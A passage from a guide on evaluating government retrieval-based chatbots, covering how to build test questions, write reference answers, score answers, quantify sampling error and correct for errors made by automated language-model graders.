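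The list of pages needs a date because a score applies only to the corpus tested. In October 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency told a parliamentary committee that the number of web pages its generative AI chatbot used would rise from 6,000 to over 18,000 by early November (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). A larger corpus lets a chatbot answer more questions, but it also adds similar pages that a retriever can confuse, so the agency would have to repeat any earlier test.

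### Collecting real questions and adding hard ones

The best test questions are those people already ask in phone calls, emails and the website's search box. Staff should remove personal details but keep the original spelling and wording. A service with no such records can collect questions from future users. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, surveyed students at a Warsaw university faculty before it launched a chatbot, and 89 of them supplied 322 different questions. They suggest that even 50 to 100 real questions are worth having.

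The questions should come from a channel like the one the service will use. The Warsaw students' questions averaged 6.8 words, and some were as short as "Timetable?", though people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot. Majithia and colleagues modelled the style of their GOV.UK questions on posts in online forums, and those average 120 characters, or roughly 20 words.

Real enquiries contain few examples of the cases that do the most damage, so experts have to add some.

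| Kind of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but costly | "You overpaid me for two years. Do I have to pay it back?" | Give the rule and the deadline for appealing |
| False premise | "When did the limit go up to 40,000?" | Correct the premise and give 30,000 |
| Not in the corpus | "Has my claim gone through?" | Decline, and explain how to check a claim |
| Recently changed rule | "I earn 27,000. Can I claim?" | Yes, because the limit is now 30,000 |
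| Near miss | "I earned 27,000 last year. Could I have claimed then?" | Give last year's limit, or decline if the service covers only current rules |
| Lay wording | "looking after mum full time can i get help w rent" | Explain that the limit does not apply to carers |

Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each question with a near miss, a version that changes one fact, such as the date or the place, and therefore the answer. A system that gives the same reply to both is probably matching the topic and ignoring the details.

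Lay wording should be tested separately. To show the effect of untidy questions, Lou and Shin added typing errors to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions and, separately, surrounded the questions with irrelevant sentences about scenery. Accuracy generally fell for the three small OpenAI models they tested, and the models' ranking changed. They present this as an illustration, and the models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a current system. Some tests should also be conversations. *RADAR* (2026) tested chatbots on 20 government services, such as renewing a driving licence or claiming unemployment benefit, using three-step conversations that open with a need stated in plain language.

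The real questions and the ones experts added need separate scores. The first score estimates how well the service will do in ordinary use, and the second shows where it fails. A combined score would depend mostly on how many hard questions the experts wrote.

### What goes wrong with questions generated from the documents

Many teams skip this work and have a language model write questions from the corpus. This is fast and cheap, but the questions are too easy. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents and compared them with the students' questions.

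| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages or documents needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that depended on the three most-used pages | 15% | 44% |
| Share with no single page that answered them | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the top five results | 82% to 90% | 53% to 55% |

Nearly half of the students' questions needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to a page. A generated set contains no such questions, so it can't test whether a system declines when it should. The last row excludes these questions, and the retrievers still found the right page for only a little over half of the remaining ones. Generating more questions would not have helped, because random samples of 165 generated questions gave much the same results as the full set.

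The generated questions also led to a worse choice of retriever. Combining keyword search with embeddings found the right page for 89.6% of the generated questions, compared with 84.9% for embeddings alone. On the students' questions the figures were 52.7% and 54.5%, a difference of three questions, and the combination took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. Keyword search has few words to match when the whole question is "Session end date?", so a team that combines the two methods should check that doing so improves retrieval on its own users' questions.

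One faculty and 89 students are a narrow base, but *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also found that grounded systems consistently did worse on human-written questions than on generated ones. The likely reasons apply beyond these studies. A model that writes a question from a page tends to reuse the page's words, and the page always contains the answer. The question also usually concerns only one page. Liu and colleagues required this in their test of government information, which keeps the questions easy to check but excludes any that depend on an exception on another page, such as the one for carers.

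Generated questions are still a good way to check that the retriever can find every page, but an institution should not decide whether to release the system based on accuracy measured with them.

### Holding back a final set

The team then divides the questions into two sets. Developers can use the first as often as they like, but neither they nor the supplier ever sees the second.

Each time developers read a question the system got wrong and adjust the prompt, the system fits the test questions a little better, whether or not it improves on other questions. In Das and colleagues' test, the system that did best on the civil code did far worse on new questions written by an outside expert, even though nobody had tuned it to the first set. Majithia and colleagues keep one of the four parts of their GOV.UK dataset private.

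When the team splits the questions into a development set and a final test set, it should keep questions on the same narrow topic together. If one question asks about the income limit and another about "the most I can earn", separating them lets developers tune the system on a near-copy of a final test question. Somebody outside the development team should hold the final set, run it rarely and report only the scores. If developers need to read a final test question that the system got wrong, that question moves to the development set and an expert writes a replacement.

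### Writing reference answers

A reference answer to a question such as "Can I get housing benefit, and how do I claim?" works best as a list of the facts a good answer must contain, each with its source and the date from which it applies.

| Required fact | Source page | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| The income limit is 30,000 a year | Who can claim housing benefit | January 2026 |
| The limit does not apply to carers | Help for carers | March 2019 |
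| People must claim within three months of moving in | Who can claim housing benefit | January 2026 |
| They claim on form HB7 | How to claim | June 2021 |
| They must send proof of income | How to claim | June 2021 |
| The benefit arrives every month | Payment dates | March 2019 |

Experts can decide whether a fact belongs on the list by considering whether an ordinary person would act differently if the fact were different. This adapts a test that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose for claims in legal answers. Under this test, experts would include the deadline but not the year the government introduced the benefit.

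Taranukhin and Shwartz would also record the kind of user, the place, the date for which the answer must be correct and a saved copy of each source. The saved copy lets a grader check an answer after the page has changed. When a rule changes, the old item can stay in the set as a question about the earlier date, and a new item can cover the new rule. Majithia and colleagues warn that their expected answers will go out of date as GOV.UK changes. A public body can prevent this by linking each expected answer to its source pages, so that an edit to a page alerts the person responsible for the answer.

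Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that preparing 250 legal questions takes 125 to 250 expert hours, including checking three sample answers to each, and say that hard questions may take longer. The project budget should include this time from the start, which is between three and seven weeks of one person's work.

### Grading the answers

Two people who know the rules should score each answer without knowing which system wrote it or how the other grader scored it. Links and layout can reveal the system, so graders should first score a plain-text version for truth and completeness, then check the citations.

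Graders overlook omissions when they have no list of required facts. In *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed a sample of phone calls that the tax agency's own evaluators had graded. For business taxes, the evaluators had rated every call accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and only 50% complete. For benefits, the evaluators had passed 80% of calls, while the auditors found 80% accurate and 60% complete. One evaluator had checked a single answer in a call and passed the whole call, although the other answers were wrong.

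The share of answers on which two graders agree can look better than it is. If nearly every answer is good, two graders who approve almost everything will agree almost all the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

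Liu and colleagues had two experts check 4,354 generated questions. The experts agreed on 96.8% of them and both accepted 94.1%, so they both rejected 2.7% and disagreed about 3.2%. If the disagreements split evenly, each expert accepted 95.7% and rejected 4.3%. Chance agreement is then 0.957² + 0.043², or about 0.918, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.968 - 0.918}{1 - 0.918} \approx 0.61$$

The Stanford graders of legal research tools agreed less often but had a higher kappa, 0.77. Liu and colleagues' kappa was low because their two experts often disagreed about which questions to reject. At least one expert rejected 257 questions, and both rejected fewer than half of those. This did not harm the test set, because Liu and colleagues dropped every question that either expert rejected, but a single checker would have missed many of the faults.

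The team should calculate kappa separately for each measure, using the scores graders gave before any discussion. Graders may readily agree on whether a linked page exists but agree much less on whether it justifies the claim. They then discuss their disagreements. Some will remain, as they did when two specialists rated passages from climate laws for Juhasz and colleagues, and a third expert settles these. If experts cannot agree on what a rule means, the page probably needs rewriting, and no system should state the rule without qualification until that is done.

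### When the reference answer is wrong

Some reference answers will be wrong, as they were in the official survey that Afane and colleagues checked. The team needs to decide how it will correct them before it sees any results. When a system's answer conflicts with the reference answer and cites a page, an expert who did not write the reference answer reads the page and decides which is right.

Checking only the reference answers that a system contradicts favours that system, since a correction can only help it. After each correction, the team should rescore all the systems on that question, including those that matched the faulty reference. It should also recheck a random sample of answers that agreed with the reference, because an expert and a system can rely on the same outdated page. A log of the changes, with reasons, lets an outsider check that nobody edited the reference answers to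 improve the score.

### Measuring a single answer

Graders first split the answer into separate claims. Four measures follow:

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved passages support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{claims that are true under the rules in force}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{required facts that the answer gives correctly}}{\text{all required facts}}$$

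$$\text{citation correctness} = \frac{\text{citations to a current page that supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Completeness is also called factual recall. Suppose the system answers the housing benefit question with five claims, citing a page for each of the first four and nothing for the fifth.

| Claim | Supported by a retrieved passage? | True? | Required fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The income limit is 25,000 | Yes, last year's page | No | No |
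| You must claim within one month of moving in | Yes, last year's page | No | No |
| You claim on form HB7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You must send proof of income | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The benefit arrives every month | No | Yes | Yes |

The passages support four of the five claims, so groundedness is 0.80. Three of the five claims are true, so precision is 0.60. The answer gives three of the six required facts, so completeness is 0.50. Two of the four citations lead to a superseded page, so citation correctness is 0.50.

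Suppose staff delete last year's page and the retriever finds the current one. The system then gives the right limit and deadline. Precision rises to 1.00 and completeness to 0.83, with only the exception for carers still missing. Groundedness stays at 0.80, because the passages still support four of the five claims. A supplier that measured only groundedness would see no difference between the two answers, although the first would turn away someone who earns 27,000.

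#### Deciding what to count

Padding can inflate these scores. If the first answer also contained five harmless true statements from the retrieved pages, such as "Housing benefit helps people to pay their rent", groundedness would rise to 0.90 and precision to 0.80, but the advice would be just as bad. Graders can prevent this by counting only claims that might change what the user does.

A measure of completeness must also count different facts. Majithia and colleagues measure recall by dividing the number of supported claims by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. Six supported claims about the income limit would therefore earn full marks on the housing benefit question. They found that claims rarely overlapped, but the models they tested without examples made on average between 5 and 17 more claims than the expected answers, so a long answer could reach the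 maximum without covering every expected fact.

Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, mark each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The middle mark helps to diagnose faults, but it should earn no credit for a threshold, because "there is an income limit" is useless without the figure. They also judge citations in more than one way. In their example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony confirms the sum but not that it was for life insurance, so the citation is accurate but insufficient to support the claim.

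Average scores can hide a dangerous answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz would give a response no credit for how it handles a high-risk question if it states an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled, however good the rest is. A public body can count the answers with at least one serious error and publish that number beside the averages. The British government judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria.

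### Measuring the whole system

Three further measures need the full set of questions:

$$\text{answer rate} = \frac{\text{in-scope questions that the system answers}}{\text{all in-scope questions}}$$

$$\text{correct abstention} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions on which the system abstains}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{questions with the same substance in every answer}}{\text{all questions asked repeatedly}}$$

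A question is unanswerable here if the corpus doesn't settle it. Suppose a test has 200 in-scope questions, and 180 of them are answerable. The system answers 165 of those 180 and 6 of the other 20. Its answer rate is 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, and its correct abstention rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. It also declined 15 questions it could have answered from the corpus. The answer rate alone counts the six unjustified answers in the system's favour.

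People should read the whole response before deciding whether it counts as an abstention. Juhasz and colleagues found that smaller models often began with a set phrase such as "I cannot respond" and then answered anyway, frequently with hallucinations. The program Majithia and colleagues used counts a response as an abstention if it corrects a mistaken assumption without answering the question, even though such a correction is the right way to handle a false premise. Taranukhin and Shwartz avoid the problem by labelling each response with everything it does: answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a fact, warning, correcting or abstaining.

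To measure consistency, the team asks each question several times in the same words and several times in different words. Liu and colleagues found that models' scores barely moved over three runs of 410 questions, but individual answers can change while the total stays the same. A system that is right 90% of the time over five runs may answer the same 90% of questions correctly every time. Or it may have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each run, in which case it gets only 59% (0.9⁵) of them right all five times, and two neighbours with the same income could easily receive different advice. Because a system can also be consistently wrong, the team also reports the share of questions answered correctly every time.

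### Comparing the system with the alternatives

Whether 85% accuracy is good depends on how often people get the right answer now. The team should therefore put the same questions to the model without retrieval, to people using ordinary website search and, where possible, to staff, and have the same graders mark all the answers.

Testing the model without documents as well shows how much the documents add. In Liu and colleagues' test, retrieving documents once raised the average accuracy of ten models by less than one percentage point, while letting the models search repeatedly raised it by 10 points. An institution that tested only a single retrieval might give up on documents altogether. If it measured only the final accuracy, it would not know how much the searching had contributed.

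To test ordinary search, volunteers look for the answer on the existing website and write down what they conclude. Liu and colleagues gave five volunteers a search engine and 150 of their questions. The volunteers averaged 92.7%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.3% on the same questions. Because the volunteers came from the researchers' own circles and had no time limit, their average is closer to what a patient person can achieve than to what most people do. A team can set a realistic time limit and record how many people give up.

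Retrievers also need to be compared with a simple baseline. In the Warsaw test, a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have found the right one for 54.5% of the students' questions, exactly as often as the best retriever. The faculty could have matched that retriever on this measure by putting links to those five pages at the top of its website.

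Staff are often less accurate than their institution assumes. Canada's auditors phoned the tax agency's contact centres 167 times in early 2025 and asked general questions.

| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The agency had reported accuracy and call quality of over 87% since 2019. The choice of questions explains part of the gap. In recordings of real calls, the auditors judged 50% of answers to general questions about individual taxes to be accurate, compared with 89% for benefits and 80% for business taxes, though these figures come from few calls. Staff scores depend on the questions as much as a computer's do, so a fair comparison requires giving staff the same test instead of using an old figure from the call centre.

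The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie got two right and the other tools got five, but six questions are far too few to rank them. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, so its score isn't evidence about grounded systems.

### Why satisfied users are not evidence of accuracy

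The Canadian agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. That figure can't be compared directly with the 17% accuracy on individual taxes, because about 80% of answered calls concerned the caller's own account, and the auditors found those answers much more accurate. The survey also covered less than 2% of answered calls and excluded people who failed to get through. Even a perfect survey would not have revealed the wrong answers, because callers don't know the rules they are asking about.

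Users judge what they can see, such as speed, politeness, clarity and whether the news is good. A woman who looks after her mother and reads that the limit is 30,000, with a link to the official page, sees no reason to complain even if the figure is wrong. Someone who correctly learns that they don't qualify may give the lowest rating. If developers use ratings to choose between two versions of a system, they may pick the one that more often tells people what they hope to hear. Ratings are still worth collecting to find out whether people understood the answer and could act on it, which expert graders can't judge well.

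## Working out how far to trust the measured accuracy

A test score is an estimate. The team grades a few hundred answers, while the public will ask many thousands of questions, and a different few hundred would have given a slightly different score. The score can also be wrong because the test questions differ from the ones people ask, or because the grader made mistakes. Statistics can measure the effect of chance, and of the grader's mistakes if experts check some of its work, but it can't correct for unrepresentative questions.

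### Sampling error

Suppose a system would answer exactly 90% of all users' questions correctly. A team that tries 100 of them at random might get 87 right answers, or 94, just as someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times rarely gets exactly 50 heads. This variation is sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of answers that were right and n is the number of questions. For 90 right answers out of 100, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the measured accuracy to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If the team repeated the test many times with new random questions, about 95% of the intervals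 would contain the true accuracy.

Suppose experts grade 1,338 independent answers from a pilot and find 90% of them accurate. The standard error is 0.82 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.4% to 91.6%.

This simple method is less reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd. For small tests, they recommend either Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval:

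$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

If 20 out of 20 answers are right, the plausible range for the true accuracy is 84% to 100%. If 90 out of 100 answers on a topic are right, the range is about 83% to 94%. A pilot can therefore measure overall accuracy precisely and still leave a lot of doubt about accuracy on a single topic, such as help for carers.

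### How many questions to ask

Turning the simple formula around gives the number of questions needed for a chosen margin of error m:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 points, the required test size, n, is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. The team has to guess the accuracy in advance, and a lower guess is safer because it leads to a larger test.

| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
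|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 90% | 138 | 384 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate implies half an hour to an hour of preparation per question, so 384 questions would take 192 to 384 hours of expert time. Preparing enough questions for a margin of 1 point would take one person a year or two, which few institutions could justify.

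The size of the service has almost no effect on how precisely a random sample measures its accuracy. A sample of 384 questions is about as informative for a service that answers a million questions a month as for one that answers 10,000.

### When the test finds no errors

For serious errors, such as wrongly telling someone that they can't claim, a team hopes to find none at all. But a system with a low error rate can easily get through a short test without a mistake. If a share e of its answers contain a serious error, the chance of n clean answers in a row is

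$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 5%, 20 clean answers have a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a clean test of that size is weak evidence. To support a rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the team needs enough answers that a system with a 5% rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For e = 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 clean answers. For e = 0.01, it gives 298.1, so the team needs 299. Dividing 3 by e gives approximately the same result.

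The team must decide how many answers to test before it starts. If the 40th answer contains a serious error, developers can't discard the first 40 and begin again, because even a poor system will eventually produce 59 answers in a row without one. With one error allowed, the test needs 93 answers to support a serious-error rate below 5%, or 473 to support a rate below 1%.

### Related questions and unrepresentative samples

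These calculations all assume that the questions are independent, meaning that the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. Test sets often break this assumption. For example, 1,338 answers might come from 446 questions that testers asked three times each. If the system is always right or always wrong on a given question, the repeats add no information, and the interval around 90% widens to about 87.2% to 92.8%.

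Questions about the same page are also related, because if the retriever can't find the page, the system will probably fail on all of them. When every page has k questions, the effective number of independent questions is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

where r is the correlation between results on the same page, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a team writes ten questions about each of 30 pages, and r is 0.3. Its 300 questions are worth only 300 / 3.7, or 81, and the margin around 90% is 6.5 points instead of 3.4.

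Miller gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for this correlation, estimating it from the results. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another test, which contained the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times the simple one. If a public body translates its test questions into a second language, the simple standard error will be too small for the same reason.

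Many published figures ignore these complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The best remedy is to spread the questions over more pages. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model for these.

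No formula corrects for test questions that differ from the ones users will ask. Das and colleagues measured an 8.3% hallucination rate for one system on Luxembourg's civil code. The 95% interval for that rate is about 5% to 14%, but it covers only chance variation among questions like those in the first set. The outside expert's new questions were of a different kind, and the system's hallucination rate on them was 33.8%.

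The same system made no errors on the five false-premise questions about the civil code in the first set. But five questions are too few to rule out error rates below about 45%, and the system's error rate on the expert's false-premise questions was 32.3%.

If the sample's only problem is that it has too many questions on some topics, the team can fix this by weighting each topic's accuracy by its share of real questions.

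### Comparing two versions

After running the old and new versions of a system on the same questions, the team should look at the questions that only one version got right.

Suppose the old version answers 352 of 400 questions correctly (88%) and the new one 364 (91%). If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference would run from -1.2 to 7.2 points, and the change might have done harm. With the same questions, a narrower interval is possible:

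$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Here b is the number of questions that only the new version got right, and c is the number that only the old version did. If the new version corrected 20 answers and spoiled 8, the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6, so the improvement is probably real. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 28, the difference is still 3 points, but the interval runs from -1.0 to 7.0, about as wide as if the two versions had been tested on different questions.

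Small improvements take large tests to detect. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a team needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. For answers marked right or wrong, his formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference the team wants to detect and d is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right. In the example where the new version corrected 20 answers and spoiled 8, d is 7%, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 600 questions. Where it corrected 40 and spoiled 28, d is 17%, and the number rises to nearly 1,500. The free software library *evalci* (2026) does these comparisons, including for questions grouped by page.

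Developers who test many changes will sometimes mistake a chance result for a real effect. If they test 20 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have a clear effect, there is a 64% chance (1 - 0.95²⁰) that at least one will. They should confirm the change they choose on the final test set.

### How automated graders work

Experts can't grade thousands of answers each time a developer edits a prompt, so most teams also use a language model as a grader. A program sends the grader the question, the system's answer and instructions that define each mark. It adds the reference answer to check accuracy and the retrieved passages to check groundedness. The grader returns a mark, often just "correct" or "incorrect".

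In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used such a grader for questions on South Korean fire-safety rules. The questions came from real petitions, and the reference answers were the National Fire Agency's official replies. GPT-4o graded its own answers, and two of the researchers also graded them. The table gives the percentage of answers in each group.

| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
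|---|---|---|
| Grader marked it correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader marked it incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of answers, but when it was wrong, it nearly always rejected an answer they had passed. It therefore passed 62.1% of answers, while the researchers passed 72.0%. It tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a short official reply, even when the detail was right. The few answers it wrongly passed were mostly vague and left out a necessary detail, such as which ministry was responsible. Listing every required fact in the reference answers and instructing the grader to allow additional true statements should reduce both kinds of mistake.

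### How well graders agree with experts

Other graders are too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a Canadian university's assistant for students who need to postpone an exam, which is close to what a public body might build. Three people and GPT-5.4 marked its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. The average correctness mark was 1.24 from the people and 1.44 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's correctness marks matched the people's on only 18 of the 43 answers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.14, barely better than chance. For groundedness, kappa was 0.40. The people agreed with each other much more, with an average kappa of 0.60 for correctness and 0.87 for groundedness.

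The assistant ran on a small model that the team had compressed to save money. When Farinas and colleagues ran an uncompressed version through an outside provider, the human raters' average correctness score rose from 1.24 to 1.43, and kappa between the raters and the grader, GPT-5.4, rose to 0.46. The grader's average hardly changed. A university that relied on the grader would therefore have seen little difference between the two versions, although the human raters found the compressed one clearly worse. With 43 questions the kappas are imprecise, but a grader that misses a weak system's faults is a serious problem, because the grader's main job is to find them.

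Graders do best when the right answer is short and definite. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports strong agreement between its grader and people (a kappa of 0.96) and attributes it to well-defined reference answers. For numbers, dates, names and lists, a simple program that compared the answers gave nearly the same accuracy as the grader. A public body can use such a program to check whether an answer gives the income limit as 30,000, and use the grader only for explanations.

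Agreement is lower on whether a source supports a claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 entries to a research competition. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch, and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Most disagreements were about partial support. The rise to 72% may mean that the assessors deferred to GPT-4o's labels, so experts who check an automated grader should mark answers before they see its marks.

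People are not always right when they disagree with a grader, though. Another assessor who reviewed disagreements from the same competition agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that its two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of claims, and that its graders agreed with one of them on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. The instructions on borderline claims may need clarifying before anyone can say whether the grader is wrong.

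Graders also misjudge abstentions, where the model declines to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a grader and a person agreed on 84 of 100 responses. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader counted the response as an abstention and the person did not. A team that measures its answer rate automatically should check a sample by hand.

A grader may also favour answers from its own model. In Farinas and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first among seven models. Two graders from other companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, also ranked it first, which is reassuring. But its lead was smaller than the random variation between runs, so the test could neither confirm nor rule out a bias. Using a grader from a different company than the model being tested costs little and avoids this possible bias.

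The share of errors a grader catches also depends on the type of error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted mistakes in extracts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5, with access to search tools, to find them. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. The overall scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. If a public body removes its outdated pages and the remaining errors are mostly missing exceptions, the same grader may catch a smaller share of errors than before.

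### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If experts measure how often a grader is wrong, the team can correct its score. The correction uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it fails. In the fire-safety test, sensitivity was 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%, and specificity was 27.1 / 28.0, or 97%.

The answers that a grader passes are a mixture of correct ones it recognised and wrong ones it missed:

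$$\text{pass rate} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for accuracy gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader passes 92% of a system's answers. It passes 98% of correct answers but rejects only 60% of wrong ones. The true accuracy is then (0.92 + 0.60 - 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 - 1) = 0.52 / 0.58, or about 89.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 897 are correct, and the grader passes 879 of them. It also passes 41 of the 103 wrong ones, for a total of 920. Treating the 92% pass rate as the accuracy would therefore give 80 wrong answers instead of 103.

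Poor specificity distorts this score only slightly because most of the answers are correct. If true accuracy were 50%, the same grader would pass 69% of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that measured accuracy can be too high or too low. This grader overstates accuracy when the true figure is below about 95% and understates it when the figure is higher.

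The rule for zero errors also requires more passes when the grader misses wrong answers. If the grader catches only 60% of them and never fails a correct answer, it takes 99 passes in a row, rather than 59, to support an error rate below 5%.

#### How precise the corrected figure is

The corrected figure has its own margin of error, since experts can only estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, the square of the standard error:

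$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + a^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}{(s_1 + s_0 - 1)^2}$$

Here p is the pass rate on n automatically graded answers, a is the corrected accuracy, s₁ is sensitivity and s₀ is specificity. Experts measured sensitivity on m₁ correct answers and specificity on m₀ wrong ones.

Suppose the grader marks 2,000 answers, and experts mark another 200, chosen at random, and find 180 correct and 20 wrong. The estimate of specificity then depends on only 20 answers, and the formula gives a margin of about 5.4 points in each direction. The experts' 200 marks on their own would give a margin of 4.2 points, so the team would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

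Automated graders often fail to make the accuracy estimate more precise than human marks alone would. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a set of comparisons between chatbots' replies, and none would have improved the estimate's precision. On an easier set, GPT-4.1-mini did. Their analysis implies that for a system with 90% accuracy, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be right about 93% of the time before the corrected figure is more precise than one based on expert marks alone. A less accurate grader is still useful for finding answers that experts should read.

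### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same marks. It starts from the experts' score and uses the grader only to adjust for whether their sample happened to be easier or harder than usual. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes an improved version as

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{experts' score} + \lambda\,(\text{grader's score on the rest} - \text{grader's score on the experts' sample})$$

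Suppose experts find 89% of their 200 answers correct. The grader passes 90% of those 200 and 92% of the other 2,000, which suggests that the experts' sample was slightly harder than average. To correct for this, the 2-point difference is multiplied by a weight, λ, and added to the experts' 89%. Software calculates λ from the data. It is normally between 0 and 1, and is higher for a better grader. Here it is about 0.66, so the estimate is 89% + 0.66 × 2 points, or 90.3%.

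With the grader, the margin of error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the experts alone. To get the same precision without the grader, experts would have to mark about 325 answers instead of 200. The team risks little by using the grader, because if it were useless, λ would be close to zero and the result would be essentially the experts' score.

Prediction-powered inference works only if the experts mark a random sample of answers from the system under test. If they mark answers that looked suspicious, or answers from an older and weaker version, the estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues prefer their own correction because it stays valid when accuracy changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But Fiedler shows that sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly from one system to another. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better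 choice for a public body, because it can easily draw a new random sample of its own system's answers.

#### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler's example compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but an automated grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying the correction formula with the same estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. The correction increased the error because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen, and a sum of 1 is no better than guessing.

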